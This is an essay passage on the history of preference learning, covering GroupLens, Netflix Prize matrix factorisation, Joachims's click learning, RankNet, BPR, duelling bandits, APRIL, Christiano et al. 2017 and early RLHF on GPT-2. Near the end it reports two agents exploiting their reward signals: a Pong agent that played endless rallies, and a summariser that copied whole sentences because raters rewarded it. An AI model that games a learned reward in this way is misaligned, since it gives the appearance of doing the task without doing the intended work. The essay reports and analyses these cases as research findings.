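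The formula uses only how far each rating is above or below that reader's average, so it can work even when people use the scale differently. If one reader scores only from 3 to 5, another scores only from 1 to 3, and their ratings are perfectly correlated, a 5 from the first predicts a 3 from the second.

Getting people to rate articles was harder. Resnick and colleagues recognised that each reader benefits from waiting for others to rate articles first. The four people in their trial soon dropped a busy newsgroup about films, because none of them was willing to read a quarter of each day's articles. The software also recorded how long people spent on each article, but did not yet use these times to make predictions.

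### Users and films as vectors

In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million to the first team that could predict its customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. It released over 100 million ratings, from 1 to 5 stars, that about 500,000 customers had given to more than 17,000 films. In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) describe matrix factorisation, the method behind most of their team's entries, which won the contest's progress prizes in 2007 and 2008. By the time the contest ended in 2009, matrix factorisation had become a first choice for collaborative filtering, according to *Advances in Collaborative Filtering* (Koren and Bell).

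Matrix factorisation gives each film a short list of numbers, called a vector, and gives each user a vector of the same length. Each position stands for some quality of films. The film's number shows how much of that quality the film has, and the user's number shows how much the user likes it. The method multiplies the two numbers for each quality and adds up the results to predict how much the user will like the film.

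In an invented example with two qualities, seriousness and action, Ana likes serious films and slightly dislikes action, so her vector is (0.8, −0.4). Ben prefers light films with plenty of action, so his is (−0.5, 1.0).

| Film | Seriousness | Action | Prediction for Ana | Prediction for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtroom drama | 1.0 | −0.5 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| War film | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | +0.75 |
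| Superhero comedy | −1.0 | 1.0 | −1.2 | +1.5 |

For the courtroom drama, the calculation for Ana is 0.8 × 1.0 + (−0.4) × (−0.5) = 1.0, so the model predicts she will give it one star more than the film's general popularity and her usual generosity would suggest. Koren and colleagues illustrate that baseline with a critical viewer called Joe. If the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and Joe gives 0.3 less, their baseline is 3.9 stars. The model then adds the product of the vectors for Joe and *Titanic*.

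Nobody types in the vectors. The software looks for those that minimise

sum over known ratings of (rating − prediction)² + λ × (squared lengths of the vectors)

where the constant λ sets how strongly to penalise long vectors, which would fit the known ratings too closely. A programmer known as Simon Funk popularised a way of doing this one rating at a time. Suppose Ben rates the war film 1.75 stars above his baseline, so the prediction of 0.75 was 1 too low. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring the penalty, the software adds a tenth of the film's vector to Ben's and a tenth of Ben's old vector to the film's. Ben's becomes (−0.45, 1.1), the film's becomes (0.45, 1.1), and the prediction rises to 1.01. Ben's prediction for the superhero comedy also rises, from 1.5 to 1.55. Ana's prediction for the war film falls from 0 to −0.08, although Ana has not rated anything new.

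A user's vector describes how much the user values each feature, as a respondent's part-worths do, but matrix factorisation also estimates the features from the ratings. When Koren and colleagues plotted the Netflix films by their two most important factors, one axis ran from lowbrow comedies and horror to serious films with strong female leads, and the other from mainstream films to quirky independent ones. These labels are only interpretations, because ratings alone cannot show which axes correspond to qualities that viewers care about. Rotating all the vectors together changes the axes but leaves every prediction the same.

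Netflix's own system had a typical error of 0.95 stars, and the target for the Netflix Prize was 0.86. According to the blog post *Movie recommendations and the time-shifted self*, Netflix never implemented the winning algorithm, partly because it had moved into streaming. A streaming service can record what its customers watch without asking them for ratings.

### What viewing records leave out

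Implicit feedback is behaviour, such as viewing, clicking or buying, that a system uses as evidence of preference. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes a television recommender that used only viewing records. These records suggest what people liked but not what they disliked. Someone who didn't watch a programme may never have heard of it, and someone whose television was on may have been asleep. More viewing doesn't necessarily mean a stronger preference either, since people may watch their favourite film once and a fairly good series every week.

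Hu and colleagues therefore split each record into a preference and a confidence. The preference p is 1 if the person watched any of the programme and 0 if not. The confidence is

c = 1 + 40r

where r is the number of times the person watched it in full. Watching 70% of a programme gives a confidence of 29, and watching it twice gives 81. An unwatched programme has a preference of 0 with a confidence of only 1. The software then fits vectors for users and programmes by minimising c × (p − product of the vectors)², plus a penalty on their lengths, over every combination of user and programme. Unwatched programmes therefore count as weak evidence of dislike. The figure of 40 has no deeper justification than that it produced good results.

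### Turning clicks into comparisons

It is hard to judge a single page by the clicks it gets in search results, because people can click only on results they see and they rarely look far down the list. One experiment on a search engine at Carnegie Mellon University used three ranking methods that differed substantially in quality, according to people's judgements. Yet the average position of the links users clicked was almost the same for all three (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04). Users seemed to click on the most promising links they saw, however good or bad those links were.

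Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, used this evidence in 2002 to argue that a click shows only that a link looked better than the ones the user passed over. Suppose someone searches for "support vector machine" and clicks on the 1st, 3rd and 7th results. If people read from top to bottom, this person saw the 2nd result and skipped it before clicking on the 3rd. The clicks therefore give five comparisons:

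- 3 is better than 2
- 7 is better than 2, 4, 5 and 6

The click on the 1st result gives no comparison, because nothing was above it. The 8th result isn't compared with any other, since the user may never have looked at it.

To learn from these pairs, Joachims used features such as a page's rank on Google and the number of words its title shares with the query to describe how the page matches the query. His program, Ranking SVM, is a support vector machine like the one Chapelle and Harchaoui tried on conjoint surveys two years later. It looks for feature weights that make each clicked page outscore the skipped pages above it by a set margin.

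Joachims tested the method on about 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund, after training it on 260 of their searches. He merged its results with Google's into one list, so that however far users read, they had seen almost equal numbers of top links from each ranking. Users didn't know which ranking a link came from, so he counted the ranking that got more clicks as the winner of that search. The learned ranking won 29 searches and Google won 13, with no winner in the other 46. The difference is statistically significant, but the group was small and mostly searched for scientific material, and the program had learned to favour a website that indexes scientific papers. The result shows that clicks can adapt a search engine to a group's interests, but the new ranking might not have suited the general public.

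### RankNet and Bayesian Personalised Ranking

At Microsoft, Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, trained a neural network called RankNet to score search results. Their data contained 17,004 queries with up to 1,000 documents each, and people had graded some of the documents from 1 (a poor match) to 5 (an excellent one). Let d be the score of document A minus the score of document B, and let P be the target probability that A should rank above B. RankNet's loss is

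loss = −P × d + log(1 + exp(d))

If A has the better grade, P is 1, and the loss becomes

log(1 + exp(d)) − d = log(1 + exp(−d)) = −log(logistic(d))

This is the Bradley-Terry loss that trains a reward model.

Burges and colleagues cite Bradley and Terry but consider their assumption too restrictive, because no set of worths can make A certain to beat B and B certain to beat C. This objection seems overstated, since RankNet's own formula reaches certainty only when the difference between two scores is infinite. In practice, the two methods differ in the targets they were fitted to. People disagreed in the taste test that Bradley analysed, and the fitted scores reflected how often they did. RankNet's training mostly used targets of 0 or 1, which push two scores further apart for as long as training continues.

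RankNet gives a document the same score for everyone who types the same query. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, a paper first published in 2009, instead rank items separately for each user. Their method, Bayesian Personalised Ranking, assumes that users prefer everything they have bought, watched or clicked on to everything they have not. For a user u who bought item A but not item B, it minimises

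−log(logistic(score of A for u − score of B for u))

plus a penalty on large parameters. The scores can come from matrix factorisation. In the film example, the superhero comedy scores 2.5 points more than the courtroom drama for Ben and 2.2 points less for Ana. If Ben watches the comedy and not the drama, the loss is 0.08. If Ana does the same, it is 2.31, and the correction to the vectors is much larger.

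The three losses have the same form and differ in whose scores they compare and where the comparisons come from.

| Model | Loss for one pair | Why A counts as better |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, as in reward models | −log(logistic(s(A) − s(B))) | A person compared A and B and chose A |
| RankNet | −log(logistic(s(A, query) − s(B, query))) | An assessor gave A a higher grade for this query |
| Bayesian Personalised Ranking | −log(logistic(s(A, user) − s(B, user))) | The user bought or watched A and not B |

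A rater comparing two chatbot answers sees both, and Joachims's searchers had probably at least seen the links they skipped. Bayesian Personalised Ranking assumes that a user prefers an item they bought to one they didn't, even though they may never have come across the second item. Rendle and colleagues acknowledge that unbought items are a mixture of things people don't want and things they might buy later. They still prefer comparisons to labelling every unbought item as 0, because a model that fitted those labels perfectly would predict 0 for everything it might recommend.

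Their approach also creates an enormous number of pairs. One of their datasets, from an online shop, covered 10,000 customers, 4,000 products and 426,612 purchases. Pairing each purchase with everything the same customer hadn't bought gives well over a billion comparisons. The program therefore draws a customer, a purchase and an unbought product at random, adjusts the scores and draws again. Random sampling also avoids adjusting the scores for the same customer and product many times in a row, which would slow training. Training usually finishes after using a small fraction of the possible pairs.

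On a sample of Netflix data, vectors of 8 numbers trained this way ranked films about as well as vectors of 128 numbers trained by a method like Hu and colleagues'. The test removed one film from each user's history and checked how often the model ranked it above films the user hadn't rated. It therefore measured how well the model predicted which films people would rate, not which films they would enjoy.

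The sizes of these scores also mean less than they do in the Bradley-Terry model, where a difference of 2 means that people choose A over B 88% of the time. In Bayesian Personalised Ranking, each user's data rank a given pair of items in only one order, so a larger difference always fits that pair better, and its final size depends heavily on the penalty on large parameters. A difference of 2 supports ranking A above B, but it doesn't show how often the user would choose A.

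### Duelling bandits

RankNet and Bayesian Personalised Ranking learn from data that has already been collected. A search engine can also learn while people use it, by testing one ranking against another. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) presented a way to do this that needs only comparisons.

Bandit problems are named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines has to spend money on poor ones to find out which pays best. In the standard problem, the gambler sees how much each play pays. In a duelling bandit problem, the system picks two options and learns only which one did better that time, and this result is noisy. *The K-Armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) points out that this approach suits cases where rewards have no natural scale, such as the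 quality of search results or the taste of food.

A search engine could run these duels by merging two rankings, as Joachims did. It makes a small random change to the weights in its ranking formula, merges the old and new results, and counts the clicks on each formula's results. If the new formula wins, the engine moves its weights in that direction. This doesn't require a measure of how good either ranking is on its own. Single duels are unreliable. If one formula wins 55% of the time, its lead takes about 400 duels to reach twice the standard error.

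Meanwhile, users see results from the worse formula. One way to measure this loss, known as regret, is to take how often the best formula would beat each of the two in the duel and add up the amounts above 50%. If it would beat one of them 60% of the time and the other 70%, the regret is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A duel between the best formula and itself has zero regret, but the engine learns nothing from it. This conflict between learning and giving users the best known option is called the exploration-exploitation trade-off. For a fixed set of options, Yue and colleagues found an algorithm whose total regret is within a constant factor of the lowest that information theory allows.

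### Recommending and asking at the same time

Recommenders can also ask people directly what they want. This makes sense for products like laptops and cars, which people buy too rarely to leave a useful purchase history. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) describe the usual procedure in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*. The system starts with a probability distribution over the customer's possible utilities, asks a question, updates the distribution and repeats. Once the remaining uncertainty is low enough, or the customer wants to stop, it recommends the product with the highest expected utility.

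Their questions are choices between several products, a format they credit to conjoint analysis. But their aim differs from that of a conjoint study. They judge a question by how much the answer should improve the recommendation, so information about a customer's tastes has no value if it would not change what the system recommends.

When a shop shows a customer a few products, it recommends them and can also learn what the customer wants from the one they choose. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* that, under general assumptions, the best set to recommend is also the best set to ask the customer to choose from, so the shop doesn't have to show less appealing products to learn more about the customer.

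Suppose half of a shop's customers travel a lot and half play games, and the shop can't tell which are which. A light laptop is worth 10 to a traveller and 0 to a gamer, and the values are reversed for a gaming laptop. The shop also sells two all-round laptops, one worth 6 to every customer and the other worth 5.5. The light and gaming laptops each have an expected utility of only 5, so if the shop shows the two laptops with the highest expected utility, it will show the all-round ones.

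| Laptops shown | Average utility if customers take their favourite | Average utility if the shop recommends again after their choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both all-round | 6 | 6 |
| Light and better all-round | 8 | 10 |
| Light and gaming | 10 | 10 |

The middle row is an excellent question but a mediocre recommendation. The last row is best in both respects, and the proof shows why some set always must be. It has two steps:

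1. The value of a set as a question is at least its value as a recommendation. After seeing the choice, the shop can always recommend the product that the customer chose.
2. Any question can be turned into a recommendation that is at least as valuable. Replace each product with whatever the shop would recommend to the people who chose it. In the middle row, the people who choose the all-round laptop are gamers, so the gaming laptop replaces it, which gives the last row.

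No set is a better question than the best set to recommend. If one were, step 2 would turn it into a better recommendation than the best one, which is impossible.

The proof assumes that customers always choose the product they value most. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) also considers customers who make mistakes. If customers pick each of the wrong products with a small constant probability, the result still holds with a minor change. If their choices follow the logit formula, the best set to recommend is no longer exactly the best question, but the gap is small in practice.

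The result also saves computing time, because good recommendations are easier to search for than good questions. With 506 products, an exact search took two weeks for the best question and two days for the best recommendation. Repeating the replacement in step 2 until the set stopped changing took 0.05 seconds. This shortcut can miss the best set, but in most simulations it led to the customer's ideal product after a few questions.

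Viappiani and Boutilier subtitled their 2011 summary "There Is No Exploration/Exploitation Tradeoff!", but their theorem covers planning only one question ahead and assumes that a customer who sees several products benefits from the best of them. The tradeoff can still arise with duelling bandits, because a search engine that runs thousands of duels may gain from showing a poor ranking now if it learns something useful for later searches.

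## By what route did these methods reach agents trained on human judgements?

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more. Somebody has to write the rule that sets the reward. For a video game, the reward can simply be the score. For a robot that should scramble an egg, the rule would have to calculate the reward from sensor readings, and a simple rule will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. In preference-based reinforcement learning, people instead watch the agent and judge which of two behaviours is better, and a program infers the reward from their answers.

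In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human preferences to train deep neural networks, an approach developers later applied to language models. They cite a 2012 paper on a robotics algorithm, which in turn cites a tool for computer artists and Viappiani and Boutilier's work on recommendation. At each step, researchers adopted only some of the earlier ideas.

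### Choosing between images

A computer artist who wants a surface to look metallic has to set several parameters with names like "Fresnel reflectance coefficient". The parameters interact, so the artist moves a slider, waits for the image, and moves the slider again. In 2007, *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*, by Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, replaced the sliders with a series of choices. Their program shows two images, the artist picks one, and the program uses that choice to select what to show next.

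They asked for comparisons because people's numerical ratings tend to drift over time. They modelled the answers with Thurstone's Case V and cited McFadden's Nobel lecture for the history of such models.

McFadden made utility a weighted sum of features, which is too simple here because more shine can improve one image and spoil another. Brochu and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings have similar values. After each choice, it gives every possible setting an estimated value μ and a standard deviation s, which measures how uncertain the estimate is.

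The program doesn't need to learn the artist's taste everywhere, since only the best settings matter. It therefore looks for the setting with the highest expected improvement over the best estimate so far, m:

expected improvement = (μ − m) × Φ(d) + s × φ(d), where d = (μ − m) / s

Here Φ is the same function as in Thurstone's formula, and φ is the height of the normal curve. The paper prints both differences the other way round. This is presumably a misprint, because it would steer the program towards images the artist probably dislikes, and the program performed well.

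Suppose the best estimate so far is 2, and the program is considering three new settings. The numbers are invented.

| Setting | Estimated value | Uncertainty | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.02 |

The program shows B. Setting A is probably better than the current best, but only slightly. Setting C is the most uncertain, so a program designed to learn the artist's whole taste would show it, even though the artist will almost certainly dislike it.

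Brochu and colleagues tested this with five people, who had to find a target image among 38 materials by repeatedly choosing the image that looked more like it. They needed 8.6 clicks on average when the program used expected improvement, 17.9 when it showed the most uncertain setting, and 18.4 when it spread its questions over the settings at random. But in simulations with six parameters, even expected improvement did not get close to the best setting within 50 questions.

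The paper lists marketing among the fields that could use the method but cites no conjoint study. The closest work it cites is an economics paper on choice experiments with paired comparisons.

### APRIL

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, wanted to train swarms of robots. An expert may know what the swarm should do as a whole but not what reward each robot should get, and may be unable to demonstrate the right behaviour. The expert can still watch two attempts and judge which is better. APRIL, short for Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning, repeats four steps:

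1. The robot demonstrates a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what its sensors detect.
2. The expert judges whether this demonstration is better than the best one so far.
3. The program updates its model of the expert's preferences.
4. The program searches for the policy that would be most worth demonstrating next.

The model of preferences needs features, and nobody had a list of them, so APRIL makes its own by grouping similar sensor and motor readings into clusters. It describes a demonstration by the share of time the robot spent in each cluster. The demonstration's utility is w · u, where u is the list of these shares and w is the list of their weights. This is a weighted sum, much as a product's utility in conjoint analysis is the sum of its part-worths.

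Akrour and colleagues fitted the weights w with Ranking SVM, the kind of method Joachims had used to learn from clicks. They did not cite Chapelle and Harchaoui, who had tried a similar method on conjoint surveys.

The rule for choosing the next demonstration comes from recommender systems. Akrour and colleagues name two inspirations for it, the work of Brochu and colleagues and a 2010 paper by Viappiani and Boutilier, who showed that the best set of products to recommend is also the best set to ask about. APRIL adapts their measure of a set's value, the expected utility of selection. For a new demonstration u and the current best b, it is

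average over all plausible weights w of max(w · u, w · b)

Weights describing the expert's taste are plausible if they agree with all the expert's answers so far. Suppose only two sets of weights are plausible, both are equally likely, and the current best demonstration is worth 5 under each.

| New demonstration | Worth under taste 1 | Worth under taste 2 | Expected utility of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
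| Safe improvement | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gamble | 10 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Close call | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.25 |

APRIL would show the gamble. Its expected worth is only 5, less than that of the safe improvement, but the robot can go back to the current best if the expert dislikes it. The close call would reveal just as much about the expert's taste, so a method designed only to halve the set of possible tastes, the basic idea of polyhedral questioning, would rate those two demonstrations equally. APRIL selects the gamble because the robot gains more from it if the expert likes it.

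With many clusters, this average takes too long to calculate, so APRIL approximates it by fitting the weights twice, first assuming that the expert will prefer the new demonstration and then assuming that the expert will not. It uses the first fit to value the new demonstration and the second to value the current best, and gives more influence to the assumption that fits more easily with earlier answers. Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut loses the original rule's mathematical guarantees.

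Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two standard problems: driving a simulated car to the top of a mountain, and choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient over 12 months. After about 15 comparisons, APRIL's policies were as good as those of a rival method that started with an expert's demonstration. But the expert in these tests was a program that applied a fixed criterion, such as the smallest sum of tumour size and toxicity, so the results don't show how well APRIL works when people make mistakes. Akrour and colleagues left that question for later work. They also suggested learning from fragments of a demonstration, because an expert may dislike only part of what the robot did.

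### Training on short clips

Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as APRIL and a 2014 successor by APRIL's developers. They wanted to apply it to much harder tasks, in which the agent sees a video game screen or controls a simulated body with dozens of moving parts. They describe the earlier methods as relying on hand-coded features, although APRIL built its own features. In their own system, one neural network learns the reward and another learns the policy.

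Three processes run at the same time. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to raise the reward predicted by a reward model. The program picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person to compare. The reward model keeps training on all the judgements collected so far, so the agent's target changes as people judge more pairs.

For each pair, the rater can prefer either clip, call them equally good, or say that they can't be compared. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program discards pairs that the rater couldn't compare. The reward model gives a reward to every moment in a clip. If S₁ and S₂ are the sums of these rewards over the two clips, then

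P(clip 1 over clip 2) = logistic(S₁ − S₂)

The method applies the Bradley-Terry model to clips. The rater doesn't say which moment made one clip better, so the network has to learn this from many comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues then change the formula to allow for careless answers. They assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better clip is:

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = 0.9 × logistic(S₁ − S₂) + 0.05

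The predicted probability always stays between 5% and 95%. Suppose the reward model scores one clip 10 points above the other and the rater chooses the lower-scoring one. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, the loss would be 10, and training would change the scores sharply to fit what may have been a misclick. Under the modified formula, the loss is 3.0, and the answer has hardly any effect on the scores.

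The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the judgements. The system puts their outputs on a common scale and averages them. It also uses held-out judgements to decide how strongly to penalise large weights, much as Evgeniou, Pontil and Toubia used held-out answers to set the penalty in conjoint analysis.

Before training the agent, the system shifts the rewards to have a mean of zero, because comparisons cannot determine where zero lies, and scales them to a constant spread. The choice of zero doesn't matter if every episode has the same length, because adding 1 to the reward at each moment adds the same total to every policy. If the agent could end an episode early, the choice of zero could change which policy was best. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks, though their reason was that an ending gives the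 agent a hint about its goal.

The two clips usually start from different situations, so a single judgement is harder to interpret. A rater may prefer a clip because the agent acted well or because it was already in a good position. But these comparisons help put different situations on one scale, which comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't do.

### What the agents learned

Most of the raters were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took three to five seconds per comparison. The researchers supplied the judgements for two of the robot tasks and for the three new behaviours in the last rows of the table.

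| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Usually close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most games, but the agent never passed the first level of Q*bert |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | The robot moved forward while standing on one leg |
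| Driving level with other cars | About 1,300 | The agent stayed level for much of the time, but changes of background confused it |

The backflip is the most persuasive result, because nobody had a reward function for it and it took less than an hour of human time. The robot tasks and games already had reward functions, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the agent and used to measure its progress. They also ran tests in which a program answered the questions instead of people, by checking the true reward. On most robot tasks, human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as the program's. These comparisons are rough, because they ran each task only once with human raters.

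In a few cases, human judgements worked better than the true reward. Raters comparing clips of a four-legged robot were told to prefer those in which it stood upright, and this helped it learn to move. In the racing game Enduro, an agent rarely overtakes a car by chance, so it gets few points to learn from. Raters gave the agent credit for getting closer to the other cars, and it learned to play better than one trained on the score with a similar algorithm.

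Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because they found it much easier for people to be consistent when comparing. They also tested whether comparisons were easier for the reward model to learn from, by training it on the exact total reward of each clip instead. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varied widely, but neither kind of data was consistently better on Atari games.

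They also tested what happens if people judge only clips from the start of training. In the table tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played extremely long rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and no later judgements corrected it.

### The question rule that got lost

The system draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs, has each of the three networks predict the rater's answer, and shows the rater the pairs on which the networks disagree most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues call the rule a crude approximation. They say the system should ideally choose questions by the expected value of the information, citing APRIL, but they left this to future work.

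The main thing APRIL took from recommender systems was its rule for choosing questions, which is one of the parts that Christiano and colleagues did not use. Their replacement is closer to the rule that shows the most uncertain setting. In Brochu and colleagues' study, people needed twice as many clicks with that rule as with expected improvement. That rule measures uncertainty about an image's value, while Christiano and colleagues' rule measures disagreement about a choice. They may still share a weakness, because both can ask about options that are uncertain but bad.

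Conjoint researchers had found that adaptive questions lose their advantage when respondents make many mistakes. Such mistakes can't explain the harm here, because these tests used a program to answer the questions, and it always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. A more likely explanation is that three networks give only a rough measure of uncertainty, or that the clips they disagree about are unlike most of what the agent does.

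Researchers also had less to gain from better questions. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari experiment cost about $25. A conjoint respondent may lose patience after only a dozen questions, so each one has to be informative, whereas a contractor can answer hundreds.

### Parallel lines of work

In 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli published a Bayesian method for learning from comparisons between pieces of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues say their 2017 system closely follows this work in how it collects judgements. The system therefore combines that approach with a training loop from Akrour's group. According to Christiano and colleagues, the 2012 method assumed that people prefer behaviour close to some unknown ideal policy, and Wilson's group tested it only on simulated answers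 drawn from their own model.

Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and their colleagues approached reinforcement learning from the study of ranking. As Akrour and colleagues describe the method, the program tries each action in a given situation, follows its current policy to the end, and ranks the actions by their outcomes. It learns which actions are better in each situation, whereas APRIL learns which policies are better overall. Akrour's group tested APRIL on a cancer problem, one version of which came from this work.

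Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for it in 2000. In the version that Akrour and colleagues compared with APRIL, the program guesses a reward, finds the best policy for it, and then adjusts the reward so that the expert's behaviour scores higher than every policy found so far. This requires someone who can demonstrate the task, and a person cannot demonstrate a one-legged robot's backflip with their own body.

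Economists had studied a similar problem, called structural estimation, since the 1980s. In a well-known example from 1987, John Rust analysed when the maintenance manager of a bus company replaced its engines. Rust assumed that the manager weighed the price of a new engine against the future costs of keeping the old one, and looked for the costs that made the recorded decisions most probable. With Gumbel noise added to each option, this becomes McFadden's logit model, except that the utility of a choice includes its later consequences. Inverse reinforcement learning with the same kind of noise solves much the same problem, using a robot's or a driver's actions instead of the manager's.

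Lambert and colleagues observe that papers on RLHF rarely mention inverse reinforcement learning, even though both methods learn a reward from what people do. They attribute this mainly to the engineering path that led to a stable form of RLHF.

### Descent, shared ancestry or reinvention?

This history only partly supports the claim that preference learning for AI descends from marketing research. The table shows what researchers took from each earlier stage.

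| From | To | What they took | What they left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjoint analysis | Viappiani and Boutilier | Questions that ask people to choose from a set | The aim of measuring every part-worth accurately |
| Viappiani and Boutilier | Akrour and colleagues | The rule for choosing the next question | The guarantee that the question is close to the best |
| Akrour and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues | The loop of acting, comparing and retraining | The question rule and the weighted sum of features |

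The connection between conjoint analysis and recommender systems is well documented. In 2011, a year before APRIL, Viappiani and Boutilier wrote that conjoint analysis commonly uses choice questions. They cited a textbook co-written by Jordan Louviere, who had helped bring McFadden's model into conjoint analysis. Their longer 2020 article also cites Toubia, Hauser and Simester's polyhedral method, as an example of reducing uncertainty for its own sake, which Viappiani and Boutilier wanted to avoid.

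The evidence of influence is much weaker after that. In 2011, Akrour's group already had a loop of demonstrations and comparisons, and chose each new policy by a rough mixture of estimated quality and novelty. The recommender research improved the choice of question, but Christiano and colleagues then dropped that improvement. They cite no work on conjoint analysis, marketing or recommender systems. They do cite a paper by Brochu, but it is a later one on designing animations.

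A common source explains the shared formula better than direct borrowing does. Christiano and colleagues cite Bradley and Terry, Luce, and the psychologist Roger Shepard for their model of choice. Conjoint researchers got the same formula from Luce by way of McFadden. Neither field needed to read the other's work to arrive at it, so the similarity is not evidence of borrowing.

Some of the practical methods seem to have been reinvented independently. Viappiani and Boutilier had already allowed for occasional wrong answers, as had Toubia, Hauser and Garcia in conjoint analysis. Christiano and colleagues did the same, but they justified it by how human raters behave and cited neither group. There is no documented route by which the idea reached them from marketing, though they may have learned of it from colleagues or textbooks.

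Adaptive conjoint questionnaires could have reached machine learning researchers through the work of Abernethy and colleagues, who described them in the language of statistical learning theory in 2008. Neither the APRIL paper nor the 2017 paper cites this work.

In the most convincing account, the formula came from psychology and statistics, the training loop came from robotics, and marketing contributed indirectly to a question-selection rule that researchers later abandoned. No record shows that the 2017 system drew on marketers' practical experience with respondents.

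The best-known history of RLHF does not mention that experience either. Lambert and colleagues begin with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which taught that people making a decision should consider both how good an outcome is and how probable it is. They then cover Jeremy Bentham's attempt to weigh pleasures and pains, Frank Ramsey's work on measuring beliefs and preferences, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility. A second strand runs from psychologists' experiments on reward in animals to Richard Bellman's mathematics of decisions over time. Lambert and colleagues include Bradley and Terry but omit Thurstone, McFadden, conjoint analysis and collaborative filtering.

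This selection suits Lambert and colleagues' argument that engineers took methods designed for clearly defined goals and applied them to vague human values, but it leaves a gap. They want to find old assumptions that have become blind spots, and ask, for example, whether the way a choice is presented changes the answer. Marketing researchers and the builders of recommender systems had to deal with such questions in practice, so their work is an obvious place to look for evidence.

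### Inherited failures and inherited lessons

A field that adopts a formula can inherit its failures, even if nobody reads the older work. The Bradley-Terry model misrepresents people's choices when those choices break its assumptions, whether people are choosing cameras or chatbot answers. Its noise scale is also ambiguous in both cases.

A remedy doesn't come with the formula. Researchers have to read about it, hear about it or work it out again. The citation trail therefore says little about which failures alignment researchers inherited, but it helps to show whether they learned from earlier attempts to fix them. For each old failure, there are four possible fates:

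- Repaired: alignment researchers adopted an older remedy.
- Kept: they knew about the assumption and retained it, perhaps because it was convenient or did little harm. Christiano and colleagues knew that comparisons leave the zero of the reward undetermined, and simply fixed the mean at zero.
- Rediscovered: they found the problem again without referring to the older work. The allowance for random answers fits this description, since conjoint researchers had already met the problem and published a remedy.
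- Neglected: hardly anyone has tested whether the problem affects alignment work.

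## How did language models come to be trained on preferences?

In 2017, the raters in Christiano and colleagues' study could judge a clip of a robot or a video game in a few seconds. Text takes longer to read, and people find it harder to say what makes it good. Two years later, a team at OpenAI that included Christiano and two of his co-authors applied the same method to language models. The studies from 2019 to 2022 used much weaker models than current ones, but they turned a method for training simulated robots into one for training chatbots.

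### From clips to text

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started with a version of the language model GPT-2 that had 774 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In one task, the model continued a passage from a book, and raters chose the "most positive and happy" of four continuations. Showing four options instead of two made better use of the time raters spent reading each passage. Because raters chose among more than two options, the reward model used Luce's formula for menus.

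About 5,000 choices were enough for this task. Raters preferred the trained model's continuations 88% of the time over the original model's, and 77% of the time over those of a model trained to score highly on an automatic classifier of positive and negative reviews.

Training models to summarise text was harder. Raters chose the best of four summaries of a news article or Reddit post, and the largest experiments used 60,000 labels. Raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying. The model learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles, but they preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the model's summaries.

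Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters checked for copying because it was a quick way to make sure a summary was accurate. The copying that raters rewarded did help with accuracy, though it wasn't the skill the researchers wanted to teach. They checked 30 summaries of Reddit posts from each of two models, and found that 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries.

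An earlier version of the study by Ziegler and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 to 10. Good raters used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model's writing changed. GroupLens had corrected for differences between raters in 1994, and Brochu and colleagues had chosen comparisons in 2007 because scores drift. Ziegler and colleagues cite neither, so they rediscovered both problems.

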